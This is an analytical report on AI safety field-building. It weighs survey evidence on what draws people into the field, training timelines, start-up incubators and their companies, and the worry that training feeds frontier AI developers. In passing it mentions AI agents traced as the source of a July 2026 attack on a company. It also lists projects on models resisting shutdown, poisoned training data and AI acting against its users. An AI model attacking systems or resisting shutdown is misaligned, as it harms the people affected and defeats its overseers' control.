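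If one funder supports a large share of a field's student groups, conferences and careers advice, most people who enter the field will have come across something it pays for, and many will sincerely list that among their top four influences. Some of them would have entered anyway, but the surveys cannot show how many, so the counterfactual impact remains an open question.

The surveys also missed people who never entered the field. Rose described the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories", with very little on people who started towards this work and then left. Suppose a student group draws ten people into AI safety and puts off ten others who would have made good researchers. The ten recruits may receive the survey and praise the group, but nobody asks the other ten. 80,000 Hours believes people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but it admits those who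 do are hard to survey. It also suspects the most capable people are the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

Bergal accepts that capacity-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating potential allies or giving power to the wrong people. She cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an example of serious harm. She judges that the good has clearly outweighed the harm overall, but she offers this as a personal best guess, and the surveys could hardly have shown that the harm was greater.

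Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* offers a rough check on some of this. It covered the wider effective altruism movement and had about ten times as many respondents as Bergal's survey. Asked what had most improved their ability to do good, 38.7% chose personal contacts, 37.1% the 80,000 Hours website and 25.6% effective altruism groups. These results resemble Bergal's, which suggests that her team did not simply get the answers it wanted to hear. However, most of these respondents were not working on AI, and a survey of members misses people the movement drove away. Personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were also the two influences that respondents most often called negative, at 13.2% and 9.6%.

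### Two careers

Bergal also asked people whose work she admires how they came to do it. They describe how they experienced the influence, but she says she chose them to illustrate the pattern, so their accounts are not evidence of how common it is.

Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, discovered effective altruism through Harry Potter fan fiction when he was 14. He went to a summer camp at 17 or 18 and made friends in the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but he still thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. In his second year, 80,000 Hours persuaded him on a call that he could try the work without committing his life to it, and introduced him to people who did it. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose to spend a year doing three internships instead. By his own account, one was of little use to anyone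 and another was a bit of a mess. Then Anthropic offered him a job, he turned out to be very good at interpretability, and after that he was almost certain to stay in the field.

The call may well have been decisive, but so may the camp, the Cambridge group or the internships. If each counted Nanda as a career gained, together they would count one career several times. The internships also suggest that a placement can show someone that the career exists even if it produces nothing useful.

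Adam Kaufman needed less persuading, because he had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, though he assumed it would not come in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the students' AI safety team, and made most of his close friends there. He met Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, at one of the team's retreats. He then applied to MATS, spent the fellowship at Redwood and took time off from his degree to keep working there. He told Bergal that without the club he would probably have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do".

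Some other accounts describe a smaller effect. Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have found his way into AI governance eventually, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Catherine Brewer guessed that being around people at Oxford who thought about AI safety made her take it seriously perhaps six months earlier, which then led to her first fellowship. If a programme mostly speeds people up, it gains months of work per person rather than a whole career. Elena would need at least two people like that to make up for her lost year, even if they were as good as she is. She might find them easily, but the gain would be much smaller than the 20 years in the top row of the table.

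### Two researchers who agree

Bergal asked several people outside capacity-building what they thought of her argument. The most useful replies came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety research, because its leaders are responsible for some of the jobs she thinks people should pass up.

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that capacity-building is "underdone and underrated". He put more weight on people who combine research with helping others into the field, because he thinks each activity improves the other. This weakens the either-or choice that Bergal's argument starts from. A researcher who can mentor a fellow for an hour or two a week may help the fellow a great deal while giving up very little. A full-time organiser gives up much more, and may gradually lose touch with the research their advice depends on.

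Shlegeris thought that getting people to reason carefully about transformative AI had gone well in the past and left the world in a better position. He called MATS and Redwood two different philosophies for getting more safety research done, said it was very unclear which was better, and judged MATS "at the very least competitive". He added that anyone who had advised against working on MATS in its early days had turned out to be badly wrong. When Bergal suggested that many prospective research hires could help to found a top capacity-building organisation, he said he did not know how many had that ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it.

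That is a real concession from someone who competes for the same staff. The concession isn't wholly independent, since Redwood has run its own bootcamps and found Kaufman through MATS, but an organisation that hires from these programmes also knows how good their graduates are. Shlegeris doubts Bergal's most practical claim. Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, and a good researcher may well be a poor organiser.

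### Whether newcomers will be useful in time

The argument is weaker if careers are short, as the table's fourth row shows. A commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI to outdo top human experts in 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at AI research, because the systems will improve faster than they do. If that is right, programmes should spend less on beginners, because a student who needs three years of preparation would be ready just as the work disappears.

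Another commenter replied that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research. The commenter thought most of it comes from helping others understand what is at stake and what they might do about it, and some from building tools that help governments or companies coordinate. The commenter also doubted that newcomers need five years of research experience, especially when they can use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge.

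The objector conceded that the argument applies much less to policy and communication, but maintained that it holds for research. In the objector's view, newcomers who can't contribute to a project have little to offer a mentor, so they miss the opportunities that would have made them useful. Even the job of managing a group of AI agents may soon go to another agent if the human doesn't know the field. The objector seems to have the stronger position on research. The reply defends training in general, but only by giving up much of the case for technical fellowships.

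Bergal replies that newcomers become useful sooner than the objection assumes. She grants that the objection has some force for work with school pupils, but says she has often seen people, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year. She therefore thinks most capacity-building would still look very good even if powerful AI came very soon.

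Kairos now estimates that its best participants need five to nine months before they can do useful work, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. The earlier figure worried Kairos enough that it considered redirecting much of its work. Under that estimate, someone starting two years before AI overtakes human researchers would have at most a year of useful work, and possibly none. Under the new one, they would have 15 to 19 months.

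Kairos based the new estimate on its staff's observations and has not published a study that follows a whole intake. Staff looked at the people they considered most promising, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, and noticed that many were moving into the field unusually fast compared with earlier participants. They gave no figures for the rest. If staff regard people as promising partly because they move quickly, the estimate will make the typical path look faster than it is. People who move into full-time work quickly also may not do it well.

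Kairos mainly attributes the change to a stronger sense of urgency, and reports that more people now drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. These people start a year or two earlier than they would if they first finished a degree or built up savings, so the time to impact falls even if the training has not improved. They also bear most of the loss if they don't find a job in the field.

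Rose found slower progress in the 2020 survey, where people had often taken two to four years to get from first hearing about effective altruism and related ideas to the kind of involvement that advisers noticed. Kairos measures from a later point, since its participants have already heard of AI risk, and counts only the best of them, so both figures could be right. They suggest that short timelines are a reason for programmes to favour people who are nearly ready over people who have never heard of the subject in admissions.

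### Six thousand applications

SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 about six months earlier. Kairos reports that many applicants cited recent developments, such as Anthropic's powerful model Claude Mythos or the "Hugging Face incident", a July 2026 attack on an AI company that OpenAI traced to its own agents. More applicants also seem to understand without much explanation how people might lose control of AI. The number of strong applications grew, but more slowly than the total, and many of the additional applications were weaker.

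This is some evidence that people can be persuaded, but it also makes it harder to credit the programmes with persuading them. Someone who applied because an AI system broke into a company already wants to help, and might have found a way into the field without a recruiter. The older argument for student groups and introductory courses was partly that hardly anyone took the problem seriously, and that argument weakens as more people become concerned through news coverage.

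80,000 Hours says that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. The best candidate is often much better than the second best, so some employers fail to hire anyone. This may strengthen the case for training and selection, because making a willing applicant capable would give the field a worker it could not otherwise have had, whereas supplying another willing applicant would add very little.

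SPAR now rejects more than ten applicants for each one it accepts, and Kairos is automating much of its screening to cope with the numbers. Selection matters more to the multiplier argument than it did when applicants were few, because accepting someone who would have managed without the programme now means rejecting someone who needed it.

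## The case for training founders, and what their organisations have done

The case for training founders is that able recruits still need somewhere to work, and new organisations would provide more places. Some of the start-ups that incubators helped to launch have now grown, closed or changed course.

### Too few organisations

Ryan Kidd of MATS made the best-known version of the argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He wrote that applications to MATS from mentors grow by 50% a year and applications from would-be fellows grow faster, but "deployed research talent" grows by 25%. Kidd would like the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 25% a year, it would be about six times larger. A tenfold increase would require 33% a year, and a hundredfold increase 78%. He concludes that founders and training programmes are the main constraint.

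He attributes the shortage partly to temperament, since people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be cautious and drawn to theory, while founders have to charm investors and release unfinished products. He adds that researchers in the field get more status and often better pay than founders, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, which discourages people with large plans. Kidd calls much of this "hot takes" and notes that, as a founder, he has an interest in the conclusion.

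His growth figures are consistent with a shortage of organisations, but they would look the same if most of the new applicants were not good enough to hire. 80,000 Hours' account of hiring suggests the latter, and if that is right, a new organisation would mostly compete with existing ones for the same few people.

Coefficient Giving is also short of founders to fill gaps in AI safety work. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project behind them. His examples include policy work in neglected countries, a better system for reporting AI incidents, and technology for checking that countries comply with an AI treaty. People were already working on some of these, but on a smaller scale than he wanted.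 Coefficient wanted to hire recruiters to headhunt founders for these gaps, and offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a recruiter it hired.

Kidd wants more founders. Coefficient already has a list of projects to start but can't find the people to start them, who may need years of experience in fields such as computer security or the politics of a particular country. An incubator can introduce experienced people to funders, but it can't provide that experience in a week or a few months.

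BlueDot Impact explained its move into incubation in autumn 2025, after training over 5,000 people. It had decided that too few organisations had the ambition, scale and speed the problem required, and that sending more people into existing ones would not be enough. It now tells prospective founders that an organisation can have "orders of magnitude more impact" than one person doing direct work. This is the multiplier argument again, and it should be discounted in the same way. If a start-up hires ten people away from Redwood and METR, the field gains no researchers, only whatever those ten do better in their new jobs. The start-up adds much more if it employs people who would otherwise have left the field, or does work nobody else was doing.

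One critic, replying to Kidd's post, agreed that many more people should found organisations but thought his reasons weak. The critic argued that if the aim is simply a bigger field, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb a great many people. The critic was more worried about the founders whom general encouragement would produce, and expected most of them to build vaguely safety-related training environments (simulated tasks where a model learns from rewards) and sell them to the big developers.

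Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic answered that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two. That is a fair reply, since a count from before that change is weak evidence of what founders will do after it. The critic would rather back people who have first shown in published writing that they understand the problem. Kidd thinks founders should test their ideas on others but don't need to publish research to do so.

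### What the incubators offer

BlueDot is a charity that gives grants through its programme. Seldon Labs is a company that runs an accelerator for start-ups in AI security and assurance. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security* sets out the terms of the accelerator's second round. Manifund and Mox organise Surplus, which opened in San Francisco in late July 2026 for software start-ups that serve the public good. Catalyze Impact ran its pilot in London.

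| Programme | Length | Money | Equity | Are for-profits admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's Incubator Week | Five days | Grants of up to $200,000 | None | Yes, alongside non-profits |
| Catalyze Impact | One round, winter 2024/25 | Access to a network of seed funders | Depends on the funder | Yes, alongside non-profits |
| Seldon, second batch | Three months | Up to $500,000 invested per start-up | Yes | Yes, it is meant for companies |
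| Surplus | Three months | $100,000 | Usually, with a grant possible for a committed non-profit | Yes, and it prefers them |

According to a May 2026 listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, BlueDot offered teams with a strong pitch $5,000 immediately and up to $45,000 more after two weeks of progress. Only the strongest teams could go on to receive a total of $200,000.

Start-ups this young often take investment on a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. If that sale values the company at $10 million, an investor who put in $100,000 gets a stake of roughly 1%, or more if the agreement includes a discount. Unlike a lender, the investor can't demand repayment on a fixed date. Seldon Labs also raises its own money through SAFEs, so its backers profit if Seldon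 does.

The programmes also look for different kinds of people. BlueDot Impact asks applicants to bring a friend or colleague but does not require them to have an idea. The pair spend the week describing how an AI disaster might unfold, calling experts and testing possible responses. At the end they can pitch for a grant. Catalyze put more effort into matching people who had not met. Seldon wants highly technical founders, especially former OpenAI or Anthropic employees. Surplus is interested in software that helps people think and coordinate, which may do a lot of good without making any AI system safer.

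Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people build start-ups, has run a programme called def/acc for founders of defensive technology. Prince and Josh, two interns there who organised a hackathon with BlueDot, describe it as a cohort that created companies. Defensive technology can include medical software or weapons as well as protection against AI.

Seldon Labs lists drift away from "safety-critical problems" among the most likely ways its second batch could fail, and promises help with governance to prevent it. But because it owns shares in the start-ups, it also has a reason to tolerate drift if it is profitable. An investor may make a lot of money from a start-up that drifts into ordinary software, whereas a grantmaker would have wasted the grant.

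### Company or charity

BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* (March 2026) makes the fullest case for companies. Josh Landes, who runs BlueDot's events, wrote it with Lysander Mawby, who went through the first Incubator Week and is now building a company. They argue that a research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers that its work matters, even if nobody uses it. They say a company learns sooner whether its work is useful, because people either buy the product or don't. It can also offer shares to early employees, and it doesn't depend on the changing opinions of a few donors.

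Venture capital offers larger sums than philanthropy. Landes and Mawby estimate that venture capital for AI was about $190 billion in 2025, and mention that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in one round, comparable to a year's giving by some of the largest AI safety funders. But Flapping Airplanes is an AI research company, so its success is little evidence of how much investors would put into safety.

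Companies may also reach places that researchers don't. Most people use AI through products built by other firms, with several layers of software between the user and the model. Landes and Mawby compare this to card fraud. A bank has to release the stolen money, but card networks and payment processors can catch fraud too, so it would be foolish to leave all the checking to banks. Likewise, a firm selling monitoring software could stop failures that the model's developer missed.

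Computer security is a precedent. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* calls it a $300 billion industry that helps internet businesses grow by earning them the trust of customers and regulators. The comparison works best where the buyer bears the loss, as a company does when someone steals its data. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the sale, so the buyer has much less reason to pay to prevent it. Landes and Mawby accept that markets are "terrible at pricing safety", but think companies can still spread safety faster than the alternatives.

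Prince and Josh express the case as a formula in which impact equals magnitude times direction. They argue that people in AI safety take great care over direction but neglect magnitude, which start-ups provide. The formula also supports the opposing case, because greater magnitude makes a wrong direction more harmful. They admit that keeping a company focused on safety is hard. To reassure readers, they mostly list companies that say they are doing this, including Workshop Labs, which sponsored their hackathon.

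*Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, by someone who gives career advice in the field, accepts that a founder can choose a company but recommends trying a non-profit first. It argues that charities bend their work to suit funders, but that companies distort theirs much more to suit customers, even if the founder is just as sincere. This is because funders usually want to improve the world too, while customers want immediate improvements to their own lives.

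The pull away from safety work may be greatest when the customers are AI developers. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post from a member of Apollo Research, favours safety companies but describes how one could go wrong. A firm starts by selling safety evaluations to developers, who also want tests of what their models can do, and training environments, and pay more for those. The firm justifies each step away from safety by arguing that the extra income will fund more safety work later. According to the post, such arguments are hard to judge from inside the firm because some of them are true. Apollo was then leaving its charitable sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must legally consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.

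Legal form gives only partial protection. ECGI's *Aligned structuring of AI startups* examines arrangements such as Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation and the limit OpenAI once put on its investors' returns. These redistribute formal control but do little to limit the informal influence of investors and large technology firms. Regardless of its charter, a young company that needs to raise more money within the year will listen to potential investors.

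Some readers of *AI safety needs startups* were harsher. One wrote that safety companies almost always end up making things worse. Another thought that AI's mistakes are holding back its use for surveillance and persuasion, so a company that fixes them would make those uses easier. A reply defending the article said there are too few examples to establish a pattern. It acknowledged that Anthropic, the most obvious example, began as a safety company and now speeds up frontier development, but said Anthropic had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The reply also estimated that capabilities work gets about 250 times as much money as safety, and concluded that the field should accept risky bets with a large possible benefit. But being outspent seems to justify only risks that are good on average, and the critics doubt that these are.

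BlueDot Impact tells applicants that a non-profit is often the best fit, and that the incentives for doing good and for growing a business line up well only "in rare cases". Surplus, another incubator, takes nearly the opposite view. Manifund and Mox expect large sums from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and note that charities can buy a company's services or invest in it.

### Judging a single start-up

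The form matters less if one can tell directly whether a product helps. Jacques Thibodeau, a safety researcher who was starting a company, asked for help judging this in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (2025). He had been getting contradictory advice for three years, sometimes from the same person a month apart. Companies that test models were accused of doing the developers' work for them, and those that automate research of doing capabilities work.

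Thibodeau asks, without proposing a finished test, whether a start-up could be worth having if it brought powerful AI slightly closer but solved a central safety problem, and whether some products do harm whatever their makers intend. His possible examples of such products are training environments, evaluations of how well AI can do AI research, and scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. He also asks what legal structure a founder should choose. One commenter classed companies working on interpretability, evaluations or security as helpful, and those that bring powerful AI closer without a compensating benefit as harmful. The commenter thought Anthropic debatable, along with firms such as Midjourney that apply AI to one task.

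*The case for AGI safety products* has firmer conditions. The product should:

- speed up safety work more than other AI work;
- plausibly still help with much more capable systems;
- lead to safer use of AI agents;
- become safer as the company improves it for customers;
- make a profit.

Thibodeau's questions were partly about Coordinal Research, which he ran with Ronak Mehta. A researcher would ask Coordinal's software to repeat a published result with some change, and it would set up a computer, write the code, run the experiments and return a report. By Thibodeau's own list, the product is doubtful because it is a scaffold. It also does badly on the first condition, since software that can repeat a safety experiment can probably repeat a capabilities one. Thibodeau had earlier planned to share some of his tools only with vetted researchers, which would have limited both the harm and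 the market.

Coordinal does better on the second condition. If AI companies automate their research and safety researchers don't, safety will fall behind, and better models would make Coordinal's product more useful. The plan looks weakest on the fourth condition. Safety researchers are few and mostly depend on grants, so the customers who could make Coordinal profitable would probably want general research or coding software. Improving the product for them would not necessarily help anyone make AI safer.

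TamperSec is an easier case. It makes a box that fits around AI hardware already in use, detects tampering down to the nanometre scale and deletes a secret key if someone interferes. A company buys it to stop thieves copying a model. A government could use the same protection to check that chips are being used as a treaty allows, so improvements made for companies would also help with these checks. The box does nothing to make a model more capable.

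### Catalyze's eleven organisations

Catalyze Impact's pilot produced eleven organisations. The table gives their plans and the sums they were seeking, as Catalyze reported them at the end of the round. The last column is a judgement about the product.

| Organisation | Plan | Form | Sought | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Test whether AI can get round safeguards | Probably non-profit | $400,000 | Safety |
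| Thibodeau's unnamed firm | Tools to automate alignment research | For-profit | $400,000 | Safety, with general uses |
| TamperSec | Tamper-proof box for AI hardware | For-profit | Up to $2 million | Security |
| Netholabs | Recordings of mouse brains, towards emulating a brain | For-profit | Investors | Neuroscience |
| More Light | Protection for insiders at AI companies | Non-profit | About $700,000 | Safety |
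| Lyra Research | AI agents that do safety research | Probably non-profit | $100,000 | Safety, with general uses |
| Luthien | Controls for AI that may act against its users | Non-profit | $500,000 | Safety |
| Live Theory | A new method for safety research | Non-profit at first | $100,000–500,000 | Safety |
| Anchor Research | Tests of agents that run for days or weeks | Probably non-profit | $50,000–200,000 | Safety |
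| Aintelope | Brain-like mechanisms for safe behaviour | Non-profit | 475,000 (currency not given) | Safety |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for staff at AI companies | Non-profit | $264,000 | Safety |

Founders could choose either form, and only three chose a company. None planned to sell a general AI product, although the two research-automation projects could have become one. These initial plans do not support the fear that incubators turn idealists into software sellers. The founders' attitudes to AI developers also varied. More Light was protecting someone in a dispute with a large AI company, while the AI Leadership Collective hoped to enrol 25 employees of such companies and help them improve safety practices from within.

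TamperSec appears to have done well. By November 2025, Kidd was naming it among the AI security start-ups with venture capital. Not all the credit belongs to Catalyze, because the company had been working full time since September 2024 and also had support from Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and def/acc. Luthien already had a seed grant when the round ended. For most of the others, the announcement describes plans from before they had achieved much, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

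Thibodeau's firm and Lyra became Coordinal, the best documented of the group. Mehta had finished MATS in autumn 2024 and left a job as a machine-learning engineer to join Catalyze. His first partnership there ended in January 2025, and he teamed up with Thibodeau. They spent much of the next six months on grant applications, none of which succeeded. A funder who had turned them both down at Catalyze's pitching event returned in April, and with that funder's money and some smaller contributions they raised $125,000 on a SAFE. They had planned a non-profit, but Mehta later told donors on Manifund, a project-funding site, that Coordinal had become a company and that any proceeds from a sale would return to their accounts.

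More than half of the money went on computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't have paid two salaries in the San Francisco area for more than six months. In September the founders joined another accelerator, 5050, where Mehta found that the other safety start-ups were also learning that investors would fund security software for businesses, but that getting strong funding for much else meant giving up a large part of the safety plan. He and Thibodeau parted in October. Another co-founder joined in November and had left by February.

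Mehta made a last attempt alone. He tuned his agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR, and raised their average score from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, spending about $30,000 on computing. But a friend to whom he showed the app couldn't work out how to use it. Coefficient declined to fund his $1 million budget in April 2026, citing a lack of research experience, and in May he announced he was winding Coordinal down.

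He blamed himself for much of this, including trying to do three jobs and showing the work to almost nobody. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also kept gaining features he had already built, which suggests that AI developers will make many of the tools safety researchers use anyway, and make them faster. He also came to think that a small grant can do harm by keeping a founder going without paying for what they set out to build. BlueDot's staged grants are open to that criticism, although they allow a team to stop after two weeks.

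Mehta had trained with MATS, Catalyze and 5050, but he could not find a funder who wanted his project at the size it needed. Although Coefficient was looking for founders at the time, it wanted people it considered qualified to fill gaps it had identified. Most start-ups fail in any field, so one failure can't settle whether incubators work. But Mehta's case shows that a shortage of founders and a shortage of funding for them can exist together.

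His complaint about investors matches what others in the field do. The six venture-backed start-ups in Kidd's list all appear as examples of AI security. Prince and Josh changed their event from an AI "safety" hackathon to an AI "security" one to attract more people. If security is easier to sell, incubators that take equity will tend to produce security companies, which are useful against thieves and spies but less useful against a model pursuing its own aims.

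### BlueDot's and Seldon's companies

BlueDot's first incubator brought seven people to its London office for five days and led BlueDot to invest time and money in one company, Exona, which received a £50,000 grant. About a month later, BlueDot reported that Exona had raised more money and was hiring. It described the product as "dynamic risk pricing for AI models", which is closer to insurance than to safety research. Exona would be doing what safety advocates want if its pricing made developers pay more to release dangerous models, but it would be an ordinary business service if it mostly priced the risk of a chatbot embarrassing the company that uses it. A month's progress is too little to tell which it will be.

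The programme's totals are hard to interpret. In May 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board credited three cohorts with 11 companies and more than $500,000 raised. BlueDot Impact now claims 50 participants and more than $10 million in outside funding. One alumnus may have closed a very large round over the summer, or BlueDot may have changed what it counts. The earlier figure comes from a summary written by a language model, so it may also be unreliable. BlueDot lists safety and security projects by alumni on shutdown resistance in models, poisoned training data and undeclared computing power, but does not say which projects received the money.

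Seldon Labs makes a similar claim for its first batch, saying that companies including Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs together raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with xAI and Anthropic. It gives no breakdown of the money and does not say which company sold what to whom. The claim comes from a page on which Seldon was seeking investment, so it is best treated as a sales pitch until the companies or their customers confirm it. Even if the claim is true, the contracts are ambiguous evidence. They would show that at least two frontier developers will pay for something these start-ups make, as advocates of safety companies hoped. But the start-ups' income would then depend on the firms whose products they are supposed to make safer, which is what worries the critics.

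The three companies all present themselves, or have been presented by supporters, as safety or security firms. Andon Labs has written about running an AI safety start-up, and advises founders to charge more because customers have few alternatives. The lack of competition may help sales, but it may also mean there are few buyers. Kidd counts Lucid Computing as an AI security company and credits another incubator, Halcyon Futures, with helping to launch it, so adding up the incubators' successes could count Lucid twice.

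A reader asked Seldon what difference it had made, and co-founder Esben Kran gave an unusually specific answer. He said Seldon had brought the companies at least $565,000 in direct investment, less than 6% of the total they raised, and had made Workshop Labs' funding round possible, which he said the company had reported independently. He also said Seldon had helped the companies become public benefit corporations and had kept out an investor who, he guessed, had a 40% chance of ruining one company's mission within two years. Nobody can check the 40% estimate, but Kran was describing what Seldon changed, which the headline figure of $10 million does not measure.

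### Founding to Give

AIM, which incubates charities, tried a different theory with Founding to Give. The programme helped people start businesses on condition that they pledged to give effective charities half of what they made from selling their companies. The products could also do good, but this wasn't required, and the programme did not focus on AI. Over two years AIM ran two cohorts, received more than 3,000 applications, chose 38 founders and launched 24 start-ups. Several founders went on to accelerators such as Y Combinator and Techstars.

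AIM then decided not to run a third cohort. It was pleased with the founders, but concluded that the best versions of the idea would need staff, connections and methods that differ from a charity incubator's. It would still like somebody else to try. The pledges depend on the founders selling their start-ups, which may be years away, and most start-ups are never sold, so two cohorts could hardly have shown whether the donations would justify the cost.

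AIM gives successors separate advice on two aims that the programme had combined: doing good directly and producing donations. It found that companies that do good directly are mostly in a few areas where profit and benefit overlap, such as health, biotechnology and climate. It does not list AI safety among them. It recommends that an incubator for these companies pick one area and get to know its customers and investors. If the main aim is donations, many companies are needed, because a few huge successes would supply most of the money. AIM suggests founding hundreds a year, based somewhere like San Francisco and run by founders working "on the frontiers of AI".

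That may be sound advice for raising money for malaria nets, but for a donor worried about AI, it would mean funding work that adds to the risk in the hope of later funding work to reduce it. A safety incubator that admits for-profit companies can avoid this problem only if it cares what they sell, including after they start to make money.

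## The objection that training serves the AI companies

A training programme can increase the risk it is meant to reduce if its graduates strengthen the companies that build AI. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Julian Hazell (2025) wrote that, after two years of grantmaking, he was surprised by how good the returns on such programmes were. He argued that paying a fellow for three months costs little and can change a career. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to stop frontier development, asked what he was developing the talent for. She thought well of Horizon, which places fellows in American policy offices, but she said that "recruiting for Anthropic is bad", so she would not be surprised if the return were negative.

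Hazell answered that participants can take many jobs outside government and the AI companies. That is true, but it doesn't address those who do join the companies. Michael Dickens, another commenter, called the concern legitimate. He guessed that the return was still positive, because far more MATS alumni work on safety than on capabilities, but he was nervous even about people doing safety work at an AI company.

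Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told anyone who had joined a frontier developer in the hope of influencing it to "wake up and quit". If she is right, a MATS fellow who joins Anthropic's safety team is a loss, no matter how few other fellows go into capabilities work.

Critics give four reasons for thinking that safety training helps the AI companies. They say that worry about AI helped to create the companies, that working at the companies changes people, that safety research improves the companies' products, and that safety staff improve the companies' reputation.

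### Companies that grew out of the warnings

A commenter on Asya Bergal's post about capacity-building argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of earlier efforts to draw people into work on AI risk. The commenter wasn't sure whether those efforts should be held responsible for the companies, but wrote that if they should, the efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far.

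Oliver Habryka, who assessed AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, similarly believes that ideas about AI alignment, and the communities that discussed them, played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three companies. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, quotes this from Habryka's reasons for closing the Lightcone offices, a shared workspace for people in the field. Habryka added, with much uncertainty, that he would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed.

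Money from the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, all early investors in Anthropic, has also paid for training programmes. One early investor later wrote that when he imagined having declined to invest, the world did not look obviously better to him.

Habryka nevertheless objected that anyone who counts the companies as a harm of this work must count its benefits just as broadly. He said the people who did the work have a long public record of worrying about AI, and that their community is one of the few that others turn to when deciding what to do about it. He thought this might outweigh the harm the companies had done by accelerating AI, though he also found it "pretty plausible" that the overall effect was negative. Bergal agreed that the benefits should be counted as broadly as the harms, and was more confident that the overall effect was positive. She doubted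 that slower AI development would have gained the world much useful time, and thought the world would have faced the same risks "more blindly".

It is fair to count both benefits and harms, but neither Habryka nor Bergal estimates how large they are, so their reply leaves the harm unproven without showing that it is small. They also treat everything the movement did as inseparable. People could have published the same warnings without investing in Anthropic or, as Open Philanthropy did, making a grant to OpenAI, so a critic can credit the movement for the warnings and still blame it for funding the companies.

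None of the three companies began in a bootcamp. DeepMind and OpenAI are older than the first AI Safety Camp, and Anthropic's founders already worked at OpenAI. If the field influenced them, it did so mostly through ideas, especially the idea that AI would become enormously powerful. A reading group can teach that as easily as a coding course can, so the objection applies to all training, and perhaps most of all to introductory courses about how much is at stake. Bergal answers the objection better for the future than for the past. People no longer need a BlueDot course to learn that AI might be very profitable, and so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now invest in it that Bergal expects new recruits to accelerate it much less than the early ones may have done.

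### Where the jobs lead

Habryka's own complaint was that some capacity-building undermines what the rest has achieved. He thinks some of it is predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad. When another commenter asked how to tell them apart, he suggested looking at where a programme mostly sends people, though he warned that no short description would settle every case. The bad kind moves people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for becoming more powerful themselves. The good kind moves them to places where their main incentive is to help other people understand what is going on, and to get it right.

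The test concerns the job that follows a programme, so a programme can fail it even with an excellent curriculum. The MATS stream in which Anthropic researchers pitch projects would probably do badly. A fellowship that sends people to write for the public or advise a regulator would probably do well. Horizon is harder to judge. Elmore approves of it, but a policy office in Washington is also a good place to gain personal power, so two of the best-known critics might disagree about the same fellow.

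Some critics think the programmes steer people towards the wrong jobs because those jobs are the easiest to recognise as success. *A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that many programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs as "a flawed proxy" for reducing the risk. In another discussion, a critic called the AI safety work of effective altruists a talent programme for Anthropic. Someone who had worked in the field replied that, in their experience, effective altruists made up over 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects and usually under a quarter of a developer's trust and safety team. But those percentages don't show where most effective altruists work, because the teams may differ in size. If they made up a fifth of a 100-person company team and 80% of a five-person project, the company would employ 20 of them and the project four.

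80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose job board many newcomers consult, openly recommends that some people work for the AI developers, whereas alumni drifting into capabilities work could be an unwanted side effect of training. In May 2023 Ellen complained to its staff that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety although some, such as IT support engineer and technical product manager, had little to do with it. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had named, on a team that handled human data, and took down a second, for a "prompt engineer and librarian", after he published his complaint. It also restored links to its article on the pros and cons of working at these companies, which had accidentally dropped off the listings. But Benjamin Hilton, replying for 80,000 Hours, said that a job at a frontier developer could be the best next step for some readers, "even in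 non-safety roles".

People who take such jobs may also change their minds. One critic once considered a similar plan for wild animals, in which sympathetic people would join American wildlife and environmental agencies and nudge them when they could. The critic dropped the plan after some interviews and a look at historical cases, and now predicts, without data, that at most one in ten researchers who join a developer for safety reasons will keep to the plan. Another commenter, also without data, thought this far too low because many effective altruists who took finance jobs in order to donate seem to have kept their values. The commenter conceded that a bank's aims are merely different from a donor's, whereas an AI company's may be directly opposed to a safety researcher's.

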